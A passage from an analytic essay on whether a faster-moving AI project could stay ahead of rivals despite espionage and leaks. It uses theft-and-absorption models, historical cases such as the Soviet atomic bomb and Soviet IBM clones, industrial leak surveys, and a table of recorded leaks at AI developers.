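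With one theft a year and an absorption time of six months, this comes to 1.5 years. Waiting accounts for a full year of that. It would be only six months if thefts came at exact yearly intervals, but random thefts leave some long gaps, and a randomly chosen day is more likely to fall in a long gap than in a short one.

If research runs *s* times faster, the gap between the two projects is *s* × (1/*L* + *A*) years of progress at today's pace.

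| What changes along with research | Gap at a tenfold speedup | Gap at a hundredfold speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 15 years | 150 years |
| Only absorption, by the same factor | 10.5 years | 100.5 years |
| Only the number of thefts, by the same factor | 6 years | 51 years |
| Absorption by the same factor, while thefts double | 5.5 years | 50.5 years |
| Both by the same factor | 1.5 years | 1.5 years |

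The gap stays at 1.5 years only if both speed up as much as research does. If either stays at a human pace, the rival stays well behind, however fast the other becomes. At a hundredfold speedup, the leader would make fifty years of progress at today's pace during the six months the rival spends absorbing what it copied. The rival would therefore be fifty years behind even if a spy copied every file the moment the leader saved it. This is more than the thirty years that Kokotajlo considered decisive, so if absorption stays slow, he could be wrong about the number of thefts and still be right that the leader would pull ahead.

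If absorption speeds up a hundredfold, the number of thefts matters much more. The rival could then keep the gap to thirty years with about 3.4 thefts a year instead of one. That increase is far below a hundredfold, so it would fit the claim that spying speeds up less than research, but the leader would still not gain an advantage as large as the one Kokotajlo had in mind. At a tenfold speedup, the gap stays below thirty years even if nothing else changes.

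Real thefts rarely take everything. If each theft captured a random tenth of the leader's secrets, a typical secret would be safe for ten years instead of one, and the gap would be 10.5 years at today's pace and 105 at a tenfold speedup. If thefts reached only one department, the rival would not learn what other departments had found, no matter how often the thefts happened.

If the rival also does research and independently makes 60% of the leader's discoveries at the same time as the leader, only the other 40% count towards the gap. At today's pace, this reduces the gap from 1.5 years to 0.6. If both projects speed up their research tenfold while thefts and absorption stay the same, it reduces the gap from 15 years to 6. If only the leader speeds up, the rival independently makes only 6% of the leader's discoveries, and the gap is 14.1 years. Having comparable AI therefore helps the rival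 both copy the leader's discoveries and make them itself.

The model overestimates how much the rival could absorb, because it assumes that absorption takes six months regardless of how much there is to absorb. After a tenfold speedup, a year's worth of secrets would contain ten times as many discoveries. Engineers who need six months to absorb a year of today's discoveries would need five years to absorb that many, and just as many more would arrive about every year. Without better AI to help them, they would have to pick out the most useful secrets and ignore the rest.

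### Secrets that expire

A secret also loses its value when something better replaces it or others find it for themselves. Faster research shortens the secret's shelf life, which is the time until this happens. Kokotajlo argued that a rival's copy of a product would be "probably already obsolete" even if the rival's AI were only three months behind and the rival needed only a month or two to work out how the product was made.

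The same invented numbers show how much difference this makes. Suppose secrets today stay valuable for two years and the rival needs six months to absorb one. To use a secret before it expires, the rival must steal it within 18 months of the discovery. If thefts happen at random, once a year on average, it manages this for 78% of secrets. If research runs ten times faster and secrets expire ten times sooner, they last only about ten weeks, so a rival that still needs six months to absorb a secret will never be in time.

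If the rival also absorbs secrets ten times faster, it has about eight weeks to steal each one and succeeds with 14% of them. Doubling the number of thefts raises this to 26%, and it takes a tenfold increase to restore today's 78%.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that the computing power a language model needs for a given performance halves every eight months. At that rate, a project whose methods are six months old needs about 1.7 times as much computing power as the leader to perform equally well. If the halvings came ten times faster, it would need about 180 times as much. These figures are rough, and both overstate the disadvantage of being late because they include gains from published research.

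Some secrets stay useful much longer than others. A setting for one training run may be useless after the next model, while a basic method may remain in use through many generations of models. A list of failed approaches can save a follower from repeating them. A secret that is obsolete for the leader may also be new to a project far behind it. If a project is behind by ten years of progress at today's pace, a method that the leader replaced five such years ago still moves it forward, though it does not catch up.

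## Secret projects in history

Kokotajlo supported his claim about leaks by citing the four years the Soviet Union took to match the American atomic bomb. He also discussed Britain's failure to keep its early industrial machines in the country, an objection he tried to explain away. Rivals obtained the secrets in both cases, but how long they took to get them and then to use them differed greatly. The Soviet attempt to copy American computers is more like AI than either case, because computers kept improving quickly while the Soviets copied them.

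### Britain's textile machines

British governments tried for more than a century to keep industrial skills in the country. In 1719 Parliament made it a crime to recruit artisans for work abroad. In 1750 it banned the export of tools for making woollen and silk goods, and in 1774 it extended the ban to cotton and linen. It did not let artisans leave freely until 1824, and it lifted the remaining bans on exporting machinery in 1843.

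The laws did not work. As Kokotajlo recalled, spies and entrepreneurs got blueprints and expertise past the customs officials. Samuel Slater, the best-known emigrant, had trained in an English cotton mill and sailed to the United States in 1789. By the end of 1790 he was running a spinning mill in Rhode Island with machines he had rebuilt from memory, using a design Richard Arkwright had patented in 1769.

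Slater's mill came roughly twenty years after Arkwright's patent, but Slater needed only about one of those years to put his knowledge to use. The rest passed before someone who could build a working copy crossed the Atlantic. Many British mechanics understood the machines, and the law had to stop all of them from leaving because an American investor needed only one.

The long wait did the Americans little harm, because a spinning machine from 1769 was still worth copying in 1790. If the industry had moved ten times faster and Slater had emigrated in the same year, his design would have been the equivalent of about two hundred years old at the actual pace of progress, and probably worthless. Smuggled machines can explain only a small part of how the United States overtook British industry by the end of the nineteenth century, because by then it also had a larger home market and many inventions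 of its own.

### The Soviet atomic bomb

The Manhattan Project, the American-led programme that built the first atomic bombs, employed more than 100,000 people at its peak. Most of them did not know what they were helping to build. According to *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, less than 0.1% of the staff were Soviet spies, a figure some AI forecasters have since used. The spies sent Moscow about 10,000 pages of technical material.

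The two most important spies were physicists. Klaus Fuchs, a communist who had fled Nazi Germany, came to the project from Britain. Ted Hall offered his services to a Soviet representative in New York in 1944, when he was 19. In April and May 1945, before the first bomb test, Soviet intelligence cables contained information from both men on how to separate uranium isotopes. Other spies supplied designs for the Oak Ridge enrichment works, data on a Canadian reactor, a tiny sample of uranium-235 and part of the bomb's triggering mechanism.

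Two spies independently gave the Soviet Union the design of the plutonium bomb, which let it get around a Western attempt to control uranium ore. The simplest type of atomic bomb fires one piece of uranium-235 into another, but it needs a lot of enriched uranium, and the Western allies had bought up most of the world's good ore. The poor ore left to the Soviet Union was enough to make plutonium. But a plutonium bomb is much harder to design, because it only works if explosives compress the core in exactly the right way.

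The Soviet Union tested its copy of the American bomb on 29 August 1949, four years after the first American test. Even with the stolen design, the Soviets had to produce the material for the bomb, which had taken most of the effort in the Manhattan Project. Soviet scientists also checked the stolen data repeatedly because the FBI might have planted false information. The leaders of the programme had reason to think they would be executed if the first test failed. Getting the design from two spies helped them mainly because each account confirmed the other.

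Historians disagree about how much time the spies saved. David Holloway, who wrote the most thorough English-language study of the Soviet programme, thought that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without any intelligence, which would mean that spying cut two or three years from a delay of six or seven. He added that spying would have helped more if Soviet leaders had paid closer attention to what they received during the war. Michael Gordin considers it an open question whether the data saved any time, because checking it took so much work, though he grants that it "saved much uncertainty". *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* sides with Holloway because checking a design is normally easier than inventing one. This seems right, but Holloway's figure is still an expert's guess about what would have happened without spying.

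Saving two years can matter a great deal. Stalin refused to support a North Korean invasion of South Korea in 1948 but agreed to one in 1950, partly because he expected the Soviet bomb to keep the United States out of the war.

Kokotajlo used the case to show that a project can stay years ahead even with spies inside it, which it does. It does not support the idea that successful spying is rare, since Moscow had the most important secrets early. Almost all of the delay was absorption time, much of it spent building reactors and plants. The nearest equivalent in AI is building data centres and obtaining chips. If this took a rival four years while the leader's research ran ten times faster, the leader would make forty years of progress at today's pace. But a rival that already had enough chips could skip most of the wait.

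### Secrets that held

The Manhattan Project kept its secrets from some people much better than from others. According to the historian Alex Wellerstein, its security staff had three aims: to keep out the Axis powers, to keep out wartime allies such as the Soviet Union, and to prevent politicians, the public and most of its own scientists from seeing the whole picture. They largely achieved the first and third aims, but not the second. General Groves worried a great deal about Congress discovering the project's cost. The FBI and army intelligence split responsibility for catching spies and were hostile to each other. The project also needed the best physicists it could get, and a significant portion of them sympathised with the Soviet Union.

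Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre, had a similar record. About 9,000 people worked there at its peak, yet German forces kept using the Enigma cipher machine until the end of the war without realising that Britain was reading their messages. Most of the public first learned of this in 1974, from F. W. Winterbotham's book *The Ultra Secret*. But John Cairncross, who worked at Bletchley Park in 1942 and 1943, passed decoded German messages to the Soviet Union.

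If Bletchley Park's staff averaged 4,000 people over five years, they worked roughly 20,000 person-years without a leak that alerted the Germans. Statistically, this suggests that such leaks happened less than once in about 7,000 person-years. An earlier example assumed that each person who knew a secret had a 1% chance per year of leaking it. At that rate, Bletchley Park would have had 40 leaks a year.

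The number of people who know a secret is therefore a poor predictor of how soon it will leak. Some people at both places were willing to help the Soviet Union, but very few wanted Germany to win. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* finds that ideology was by far the most important motive of the Manhattan Project's spies. It predicts that money and nationalism will matter more in AI, where private companies do most of the work. Faster research would do little to strengthen nationalism or ideology, but it could make a rival willing to pay more for secrets.

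### Soviet copies of American computers

In 1964 IBM announced the System/360, a family of computers of different sizes that could all run the same programs. Most Soviet computers could not share programs, and Soviet planners wanted a similar family, called Ryad ("row"). In January 1967 a government commission recommended that Ryad follow IBM's design so that it could use the large stock of IBM software, according to the Russian Virtual Computer Museum's *Historic Review on the ES Computers Family*, an account by a former chief designer of the series. *How IBM Won* (Bodrova and Kalinov, 2025) uses declassified Soviet documents to explain the choice. By 1967 the Soviet leadership had accepted that its earlier efforts to speed up computer development had failed and that the gap with advanced countries was still growing.

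In 1969 the deputy chief designer responsible for software proposed following the computers of ICL and Siemens, two European companies that were willing to help, instead of IBM's. Most of his colleagues objected that IBM's software was better and that they could obtain it despite the American embargo. At about the same time, the mathematician A. A. Dorodnitsyn told officials that Soviet software was at roughly the American level of 1960, nine years behind. The government confirmed the choice of IBM in December 1969.

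The Soviet Union secretly acquired an unknown number of System/360 computers in the mid-to-late 1960s, according to the CIA's *Soviet RYAD Computers* (1977). Time magazine reported that KGB agents had evidently taken one from West Germany. But the chief designer wrote that the engineers had neither proper documentation nor working IBM machines. Both accounts may be partly true, since a stolen computer in one institute was of little use to engineers in another.

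East German engineers copied IBM most closely. They took an IBM computer apart, measured its parts and circuits, and needed at least 7,000 person-years of work to reach a production prototype. Their machine was the most reliable in the series and could run one of IBM's operating systems unmodified. Soviet engineers copied the overall design but used their own components. This made IBM's lowest-level code practically useless to them, because IBM had written it for circuits that ran at different speeds.

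The CIA's *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers* (1980) reports that Soviet specialists had studied IBM's programs thoroughly within a year or two of their release. Yet the Soviet Union and its allies took about as long to duplicate IBM's operating systems as IBM had taken to develop them. They ran into many small incompatibilities, and young programmers found the work tedious. The copiers also could not learn from documents how to test a large software system and make its parts work together. The report found, however, that technical documents, both public and proprietary, had helped them more than IBM's hardware had.

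Some of the Western ideas that Soviet engineers followed were out of date or had never worked well. One of the larger Soviet models used circuit boards with twelve layers, probably because Western publications had praised such boards. The Soviet engineers apparently didn't know that American designers had since lost enthusiasm for them, because every extra layer meant more defective boards. The Americans typically used no more than four layers.

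Copying also had a drawback for the Soviet Union. According to Kuzminskiy (2023), the first computers in the copied series were slower than the BESM-6, a Soviet design already in use.

### How far behind the copies were

According to the CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985), the first Ryad computers arrived seven to eight years after their IBM counterparts, as did the second generation at the end of the 1970s. Accounting for quality and the numbers produced would add about four years to this lag. Asia Times (2022) puts the lag in electronics generally at seven to ten years by the late 1980s.

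| Period | Technology | Estimated Soviet lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1969 | Software | About 9 years | Dorodnitsyn, in the Russian Virtual Computer Museum's account |
| Early 1970s | First Ryad computers | 7 to 8 years | CIA, 1985 |
| Mid-1970s | General-purpose computers | About 7 years | CIA, 1980 |
| Late 1970s | Second generation of Ryad | 7 to 8 years | CIA, 1985 |
| 1984 | Memory chips | 3 to 5 years | CIA, 1985 |
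| 1984 | Microprocessors | 4 to 6 years | CIA, 1985 |
| 1984 | High-performance magnetic disks | About 10 years | CIA, 1985 |
| Late 1980s | Electronics in general | 7 to 10 years | Asia Times |

The estimates measure different things, so the table cannot show a precise trend, but nothing in it suggests that the Soviet Union was catching up. The lag in large computers stayed about the same from one generation to the next, as one would expect if a rival copies finished products and needs a fixed time to do so. The CIA's 1980 report had predicted a longer lag, with the Soviet bloc in the late 1980s using computers comparable to Western models of the early 1970s.

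Even when the Soviet Union stayed the same number of years behind in chipmaking, the gap in performance widened. Freethink's *Why the USSR and China fell behind the US* attributes much of the Soviet difficulty to Moore's law, the doubling of transistors on a chip roughly every two years. At that rate, a chip seven years behind has about an eleventh of the transistors. If the doublings had come ten times faster, the Soviet Union would have had to cut a seven-year lag to about eight months just to stay at an eleventh.

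Soviet leaders wanted to copy American chips much faster than they managed to. The CPU Shack's *Soviet’s First Planar Integrated Circuits* (2025) quotes Chris Miller's book *Chip War* on an early American chip that a Soviet student brought back from Pennsylvania. Alexander Shokin, the official in charge of microelectronics, ordered his engineers to copy it "one-for-one" and gave them three months. The CIA estimated in 1985 that a Soviet team needed one to four years to work out how a microprocessor was made. The copies it listed came four to seven years after the originals, so in many cases obtaining a chip and setting up production seem to have taken at least as long as understanding it. According to Freethink, the CIA also slowed the copying by making sure many of the American chips the Soviets obtained were faulty.

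Technology transfer could fail even when the supplier helped willingly and fully. In 1976 a Japanese company handed over a finished factory in Soviet Armenia, with extensive documentation, for making plated-wire memory, a type of computer memory that withstands radiation. The factory's rated capacity was 120 million bits a year, but it produced fewer than eight million in its first 18 months, less than a twentieth of its capacity for that period. The CIA's informants blamed the poor quality of Soviet metals. The Japanese company itself stopped making plated-wire memory in 1976.

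Software was very different, because even a novice could immediately copy a stolen program, according to the same CIA report. But a program is only easy to copy for someone who has a machine that can run it, which is why Soviet programmers spent years on IBM's operating systems. Model weights also need a machine that can run them, so a thief without suitable chips would face a problem more like the Soviet one.

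### Was the speed of the field to blame?

The Soviet Union fell behind despite what the CIA's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985) described as a "massive, well-organized campaign" to obtain Western technology. In most fields the campaign, together with Soviet research, seems to have worked. According to a 1983 American intelligence estimate, which appears in the CIA's *Declassification Review of NIE 11-12-83, Volumes I and II*, the Soviet Union had narrowed the American lead in nearly all key military technologies to about five years on average. In some important areas of computing, however, it was as much as 15 years behind.

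Soviet copying may have failed because computing moved too fast, which would be good news for a leader in AI, but the Soviet economy was also especially bad at computing. In its 1985 report, the CIA blamed production quotas that rewarded quantity over quality, managers with little reason to take risks, and officials who feared that computers would weaken their control of information. It also blamed secrecy between institutes, which often led them to solve the same problem twice. Miller told Freethink that the United States had a vast civilian market for chips. The CIA thought that large production volumes had helped American companies find and fix manufacturing faults.

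Most AI companies that might copy a leader today have none of these handicaps. They have many users, and they work in market economies or, in China, in an economy where technology companies compete fiercely. The Soviet lag is therefore probably closer to the longest time a determined copier would need than to the typical time. The exception is a rival without access to advanced chips, because much of the Soviet Union's trouble came from components its factories could not make well.

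### Weapons that are harder to copy

Some theories of international relations hold that countries that start late have an "advantage of backwardness", since they can use what the leaders have already discovered. *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) argues that this advantage no longer applies to advanced weapons. It claims that military technology has become so much more complex that copying it is harder now than it was a century ago, even though spies can steal files over the internet and companies trade across the world.

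*Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* compares two rivalries. Before the First World War, Imperial Germany built battleships comparable to Britain's *Dreadnought*, which had made earlier battleships obsolete. China has tried to match American stealth fighters and was still struggling when the article was published. The article attributes the difference to changes in weapons production that make it harder for a copy to perform as well as the original. In War on the Rocks, the same two researchers explained that a modern aircraft has so many interacting parts that a tiny imperfection can make the whole system fail or leave it open to enemy countermeasures. Engineers remove these imperfections through years of testing, and stolen drawings do not contain everything the engineers learn.

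The comparison has weaknesses. It involves two pairs of countries in different centuries, and Germany in 1906 was much closer to Britain in industrial skill than China was to the United States when it began work on stealth aircraft. A copier also may not need an equal weapon. A larger number of somewhat worse fighters could be enough, and a country can develop missiles or radar that make the leader's aircraft less useful. Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues debated the article in the same journal later that year (*Correspondence*, 2019), and Gilli and Gilli replied.

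For AI, the argument applies much more to training methods than to finished weights. Training a leading model involves large clusters of chips, long sequences of data preparation and many settings that engineers adjust by experience, so a stolen description of the method could leave out details that matter. The aircraft and the Soviet difficulties with IBM's operating systems are similar cases. But a perfect copy of the weights contains all the results of the leader's testing, so complexity would protect a developer more if its methods leaked than if its weights did.

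### What the cases leave out

Nobody can estimate from these examples how often a secret project of a given size leaks. Historians write about the atomic spies because they succeeded and about Bletchley Park because its secret held for so long. Many other secret projects left no such story, and we don't know how many there were.

Successful spying also tends to stay hidden. The authorities discovered Alan Nunn May, who had supplied the Canadian reactor data, in 1946. They identified Fuchs only in 1949, by decoding Soviet cables, long after he had passed on what he knew about the bomb. The public learned about Hall when the United States declassified the cables in 1995. Historians still do not know who supplied some of the data on plutonium. A count of exposed spies at the end of 1948 would have missed Fuchs and Hall, the two most important. A company that judges its security by the thefts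 it has discovered may also be missing the most serious ones.

The examples also include no speedup of the kind Kokotajlo had in mind. Measuring how much leaks increase when research speeds up would require observing similar projects at an ordinary pace and at ten times that pace. Comparing different fields is a poor substitute. The Soviet Union took longer to copy computers, which were improving quickly, than to copy the atomic bomb, but the two efforts also differed in urgency, funding and the kind of manufacturing they required.

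The delays are more informative. Slater needed about a year to use what he knew, the Soviet bomb programme needed more than four years, and the programmers who adapted IBM's operating systems took about as long as IBM did. If a rival in AI needed even one year, a leader whose research ran a hundred times faster would have a lead more than three times as long as the 0.3 years that Kokotajlo considered decisive. But all these people worked without AI, and a rival whose AI was nearly as good as the leader's might need much less time, except where it had to build factories first.

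## Surveys and statistics on how fast secrets get out

Historians write about secrets that have remarkable stories, so their cases are a poor guide to how long an ordinary secret lasts. Economists have surveyed companies instead. In 1985 Edwin Mansfield published a survey of 100 American firms. Rivals generally knew of a firm's decision to develop a new product or process within about 12 to 18 months, and they generally knew in detail how it worked within about a year of its development.

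A faster leader gains from these delays only if they shrink by a smaller factor than research speeds up. The surveys can't show what would happen at ten or a hundred times today's pace, but they give some idea of whether the delays shrink when technology or research changes.

### The same questions thirty years later

*Information Leakage, Imitation, and the Patent System* (Czarnitzki and Van Criekingen, 2021) analysed a 2014 survey that put Mansfield's questions to companies in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium. The sample was 423 small and medium-sized firms that did research, with 46 employees on average. Of these, 65% said important research decisions had leaked to competitors, and 46% said somebody had copied their products or processes in the past ten years.

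The 82 firms that estimated how long the leak took gave an average of 14.9 months, in the middle of Mansfield's range. Czarnitzki and Van Criekingen concluded that their findings contradict the expectation that email and the web, which had spread between the two surveys, would make leaks faster.

This moderately supports Kokotajlo's claim. He assumed that the internet would stay much as it is during a speedup, and the delay hardly changed here even though the internet went from almost no use to universal use. But the comparison is rough, because Mansfield surveyed large American firms that did a lot of research, while the Flemish firms were small and presumably had fewer competitors watching them. Secrets may now get out faster among similar firms, and this difference could hide it. In trial interviews, managers also found the question about timing hard to answer, and only about a fifth of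 the sample gave a figure.

Companies may also have become more careful. Cohen, Nelson and Walsh surveyed American manufacturers after Mansfield's study and found that firms in most industries were using secrecy to protect new products much more than in the early 1980s. If information travelled faster but firms guarded it better, the delay could have stayed the same. AI tools might have a similarly mixed effect.

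In the Flemish survey, only a tenth of leaks happened in the first six months. If a leak were equally likely in every month and took 14.9 months on average, a third would have happened by then.

| Time until competitors knew | Share of firms in the survey | Share expected if every month carried the same risk |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 6 months | 10% | 33% |
| 6 to 12 months | 32% | 22% |
| 12 to 18 months | 28% | 15% |
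| 18 months or more | 30% | 30% |

Some of this may come from managers rounding their answers to a year. If the pattern is real, it has two possible explanations, with opposite implications for a speedup.

News may need time to travel from person to person. An engineer tells a friend, who mentions it to a colleague months later. If so, faster research would not speed this up, and a project that took under four months instead of three years would usually be over before its rivals heard of it.

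Alternatively, leaks may follow the stages of a project. Competitors notice when a firm hires specialists, orders unusual equipment or shows a prototype to customers. In a project that ran ten times faster, these stages and the leaks that come with them would arrive ten times sooner, so the leak rate per unit of progress would stay the same. The Flemish survey hints that outside contacts matter, since each additional outside consultant working on a firm's research was associated with an increase of about 2.4 percentage points in the likelihood of a leak. The survey does not show whether the consultants were the source of the leaks, or at what stage of the project any consultant leaked information.

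### Learning about a product and copying it

A competitor that knows how a product works still has to make its own version. The Flemish firms that had been copied said their products were copied an average of 19 months after launch. The share copied within 18 months is 67% according to the paper's text, but 57% according to the counts in its table.

In 1981, Mansfield and two colleagues found that imitating a product cost about two thirds as much as inventing it, according to *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* (Adams, Clemmons and Stephan, 2006). Imitators were presumably repeating much of the inventor's work, which supports Davidson's view that AI would speed up copying too. However, part of the cost will have been factories and equipment.

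Patents slowed imitators only somewhat. Mansfield and his colleagues found that competitors had copied about 60% of the patented innovations in their sample within four years. In Flanders, firms with more patents per employee were less likely to report imitation, but patents made no significant difference to whether their research decisions leaked. A leak made later imitation about 17 percentage points more likely.

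### Does more research mean more leaks?

The Flemish data also allow a rough test of the claim. Firms that spent more on research per employee were somewhat more likely to report a leak, by about 0.13 percentage points for each additional €1,000. The average firm spent about €30,000 per employee. A firm that spent twice as much would be about 69% likely to report a leak, compared with 65% for the average firm.

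A firm counts only once in these figures, however many leaks it has had, so the number of leaks must have risen by more than the number of firms reporting one. If leaks occur at random, the change from 65% to 69% corresponds to about 11% more leaks. A firm doing twice as much research would then have 44% fewer leaks per euro spent. By this estimate, the calendar leak rate rises "only a bit" when a firm does more research, as Kokotajlo expected.

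The exact figure is unreliable because the statistical uncertainty ranges from no increase to an increase of about 25%. The survey also compared firms that do more research with firms that do less, whereas a speedup would change the pace of research within one firm.

### Fast fields and slow fields

If secrets leaked sooner from faster-moving industries, that would suggest that leaks keep up with research. Adams and colleagues measured something close to this, using published papers and patents rather than secrets. They collected about 230,000 scientific papers that 200 large American companies published between 1981 and 1999, and recorded how long other companies took to cite them. Citations between companies were most frequent after 3.3 years for papers and 4.8 years for patents.

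Research from the same scientific field took about twice as long to reach the slowest industry as the fastest. It reached drug, biotechnology, and electrical and communications equipment companies quickly, and metals and machinery companies slowly. This fits the idea that knowledge spreads faster where research moves faster, but a twofold difference between industries as different as biotechnology and metals is small compared with a tenfold speedup.

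Adams and colleagues traced the differences to two causes. Lags were longer in fields where journals were slow to publish, and shorter in industries whose companies did a lot of research. The second cause suggests that a follower with more research capacity picks up other people's results sooner. AI could give followers that capacity and make it harder for a leader to stay ahead.

However, a field's pace does not predict its lag well. Among universities, citations peaked after 1.75 years in physics and 4.25 years in computer science, the slowest of the six fields, even though computing was advancing quickly in the 1980s and 1990s. Slow refereeing at computer science journals explains part of the field's long lag.

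There is also a difficulty in the way the study measured speed. It assumed that the chance of a citation after *L* years is proportional to

e^(−*aL*) × (1 − e^(−*bL*)).

The first factor falls as a paper goes out of date, and the second rises as news of it spreads. In the estimates, *b* is so small that the peak comes at almost exactly 1/*a* years. For chemistry, *a* is 0.351 per year, so the peak comes at 2.85 years. The reported lag therefore depends almost entirely on how fast papers go out of date. If results in a field went out of date twice as fast, the lag would be half as long, even if news of them spread no faster.

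A comparison within companies avoids some of these problems. Companies' citations of their own papers peaked after 1.7 years, about 1.6 years sooner than their citations of other companies' papers. Companies probably get much of this advantage by reading their own work before a journal publishes it. A company that never published would keep the advantage longer, but its discoveries would not appear in the data.

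### Why companies tolerate leaks

Levin, Klevorick and colleagues (1987) surveyed 650 research managers in 130 lines of business for *Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development*. They asked managers about their industries instead of their own firms, so that nobody had to reveal company policy. The managers generally rated a head start as better protection than secrecy. They considered secrecy more useful for manufacturing processes than for products, which customers and competitors can take apart.

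Schrader (1990) reports in *Informal Technology Transfer Between Firms* that most of the managers also thought competitors could duplicate a typical unpatented innovation in a reasonable time and for considerably less than the inventor had spent. Answers varied a lot between industries and among managers in the same industry, so an average over all of manufacturing is a poor guide to any one business.

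Levin and colleagues doubted that stronger protection always helps innovation. Their example was the semiconductor industry of the 1950s and 1960s, where companies built on one another's advances and progress was rapid. A company in such an industry could lose more than it gains by keeping everything secret. Christiano made a similar argument about AI projects that refuse to trade.

Schrader's own survey of 294 technical managers at American steel companies shows how freely employees can share. Over one year, 85% of them received a request for specific technical information from a colleague at another firm, and 83% gave such information at least once. Only 2% of those asked never helped. In one case, a superintendent who could not get a new casting machine to work called a man he knew from engineering association meetings. The man worked for a direct competitor that used the same machine,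 and he explained how to fix the problem.

Much of this sharing was deliberate trade rather than carelessness. The superintendent now owed a favour, and managers could choose what to give away. Schrader argued that steel companies competed more on quality than on production costs, so advice on saving money hurt the giver less than advice on making better steel. His data suggested that firms whose employees traded information this way did somewhat better economically.

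His reasoning implies that faster research could make people talk more, because a company loses less from a leak when competitors would soon find out anyway. If secrets last ten weeks instead of two years, an engineer may see little harm in answering a friend's question about last month's method. The secrets leaked this way would be the least valuable ones.

The same reasoning works against a follower that has fallen far behind. People trade information with those who can offer something useful in return, and a project years ahead of the others has little to learn from them, so its employees would have less reason to talk, at least for professional advantage. Informal exchange might therefore keep closely matched projects at a similar level, but dwindle once one of them had pulled far ahead.

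### What spying did for East Germany

Surveys of companies mostly capture information that gets out through gossip, departing employees and products on sale. The best statistical evidence on organised spying comes from East Germany, whose foreign intelligence service kept records of what its informants sent home. *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020) uses these records from 1970 to 1989 to compare how much information each East German industry received with later changes in its productivity gap with West Germany.

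The gap between East and West German industries narrowed significantly where spies had supplied more information. Relatively few pieces of high-quality information accounted for most of the benefit, so counting thefts would have been a bad way to measure what East Germany gained. The benefit was also larger in industries that were close to the West German level. This supports the idea that a project just behind the leader can use stolen research better than one far behind.

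The intelligence service may have concentrated on technologies in which East German industry was about to invest anyway, which would make spying look more useful than it was. East German engineers may also have stopped doing some research because they could get the answers from abroad. A change in productivity already includes any resulting loss. But a follower that gives up its own research depends on a continued supply of stolen information. If the leader sped up tenfold while that information kept arriving at the old pace, such a follower would fall behind much faster than one that had kept doing its own research.

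### The chance that somebody talks

Kokotajlo argued that a short project leaves little time for leaks, and a formula shows how much this helps. If *N* people know a secret and each has a small, independent chance *p* of leaking it in a year, the chance of at least one leak in *t* years is

1 − (1 − *p*)^(*Nt*).

When this chance is small, it is roughly *N* × *p* × *t*. With the same staff and the same risk per person, a project that takes a tenth of the time therefore has about a tenth of the chance of a leak before it finishes.

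The physicist David Robert Grimes used a similar formula in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016) to estimate how long large conspiracies could stay hidden. He based *p* on three secrets that had come out: the mass surveillance that Edward Snowden revealed, faulty forensic work at the FBI, and the Tuskegee study, in which American doctors left men with syphilis untreated. His lowest estimate was about four leaks per million people per year. At that rate, a secret shared by about 2,500 people has a 5% chance of coming out within five years.

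The estimate has errors in both directions. Grimes used only secrets that got out, which makes people look less discreet than they are. But he also counted very large numbers of people as knowing the secrets, including many who probably didn't, which makes those who did know look more discreet. His formula also treats the chance of a leak in one year as if it were a rate, so even if everyone involved were certain to talk, it would give only a 63% chance of exposure in the first year. This error hardly matters when the chance of a leak is small. A more serious limitation here is that Grimes studied public exposure, which doesn't include a spy secretly passing files to a rival.

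PERSEREC, a research centre of the US Defense Department, keeps a database of Americans convicted or suspected of espionage. Its 2017 report by Katherine Herbig covered 209 people between 1947 and 2015, or about three a year. If about three million Americans had access to classified information at any one time, the rate was about one spy per million people with access per year. Counting undetected spies would raise the rate, perhaps by a lot.

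The following table applies several rates to a project with 500 people who know its secrets. The Bletchley Park limit and the invented 1% come from earlier examples.

| Leaks per person per year | Chance of a leak in 3 years | Chance of a leak in 0.3 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 (known American spies) | 0.15% | 0.015% |
| 4 in 1,000,000 (Grimes's lowest estimate) | 0.6% | 0.06% |
| 1 in 7,000 (upper limit for Bletchley Park) | 19% | 2.1% |
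| 1 in 100 (invented) | Almost 100% | 78% |
| More than 1 (technical advice between steel firms) | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

In the first three rows, finishing ten times sooner cuts the risk about tenfold. It helps much less in the fourth row and not at all in the fifth, where so many people talk that the secret gets out even if the project takes only a few months.

The benefit also applies only to each individual project. A laboratory that finishes in 0.3 years will normally start something else, so over three years it will complete ten projects instead of one. If the risk per person stays the same, so does the chance of at least one leak in those three years. But each leak now exposes only one project out of ten, provided that people know only about their current project. If everyone can read the files of all the earlier projects, most of this protection disappears.

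The rates in the table differ by a factor of more than a million because few people ever consider the crime of handing over a secret file, while many engineers answer technical questions as a normal part of their work. An AI company's model weights are more like the secret file, but much of its know-how is more like the advice that steel managers gave over the telephone. Ideas could therefore leak from even a very short project whose weights stayed secret.

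## Recorded leaks and thefts at AI developers

Nobody keeps a public register of leaks at AI developers, so any count has to rely on court files, company statements and press reports. The table lists seven cases since 2022 in which research, code or model weights left a developer of large AI models against its wishes. It leaves out stolen customer data, distillation campaigns and break-ins by AI agents. A court or the company concerned has confirmed every case except the one at xAI, where the accused engineer denies wrongdoing.

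| When | Developer | What got out | Route | Time until discovery | Use by a rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2022 to May 2023 | Google | Over 1,000 files on AI chips and data centres | Employee | 19 months after the first upload | None shown |
| Early 2023 | OpenAI | Details of AI designs from an internal forum | Intrusion | A few months at most | None known |
| March 2023 | Meta | Weights of the LLaMA models | Probably someone Meta had given them to | Almost none, since the copy was public | Wide use by outsiders |
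| January 2024 | Mistral | Weights of an older model | A customer's employee | Days, since the copy was public | None known |
| 2025 | xAI | The "entire code base", according to xAI | Employee | Known by late August 2025 | None shown |
| March 2026 | Anthropic | Drafts about the unreleased model Claude Mythos | Unsecured data store | Unknown | None known |
| March 2026 | Anthropic | Source code of the programming tool Claude Code | Packaging error | Hours | Outsiders copied it widely |

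### Weights, a forum and two accidents

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later somebody leaked the files on the message board 4chan, and within days programmers had the smallest model running on ordinary laptops. Keeping the weights secret would not have mattered for long, because Meta released a better successor to the public that July.

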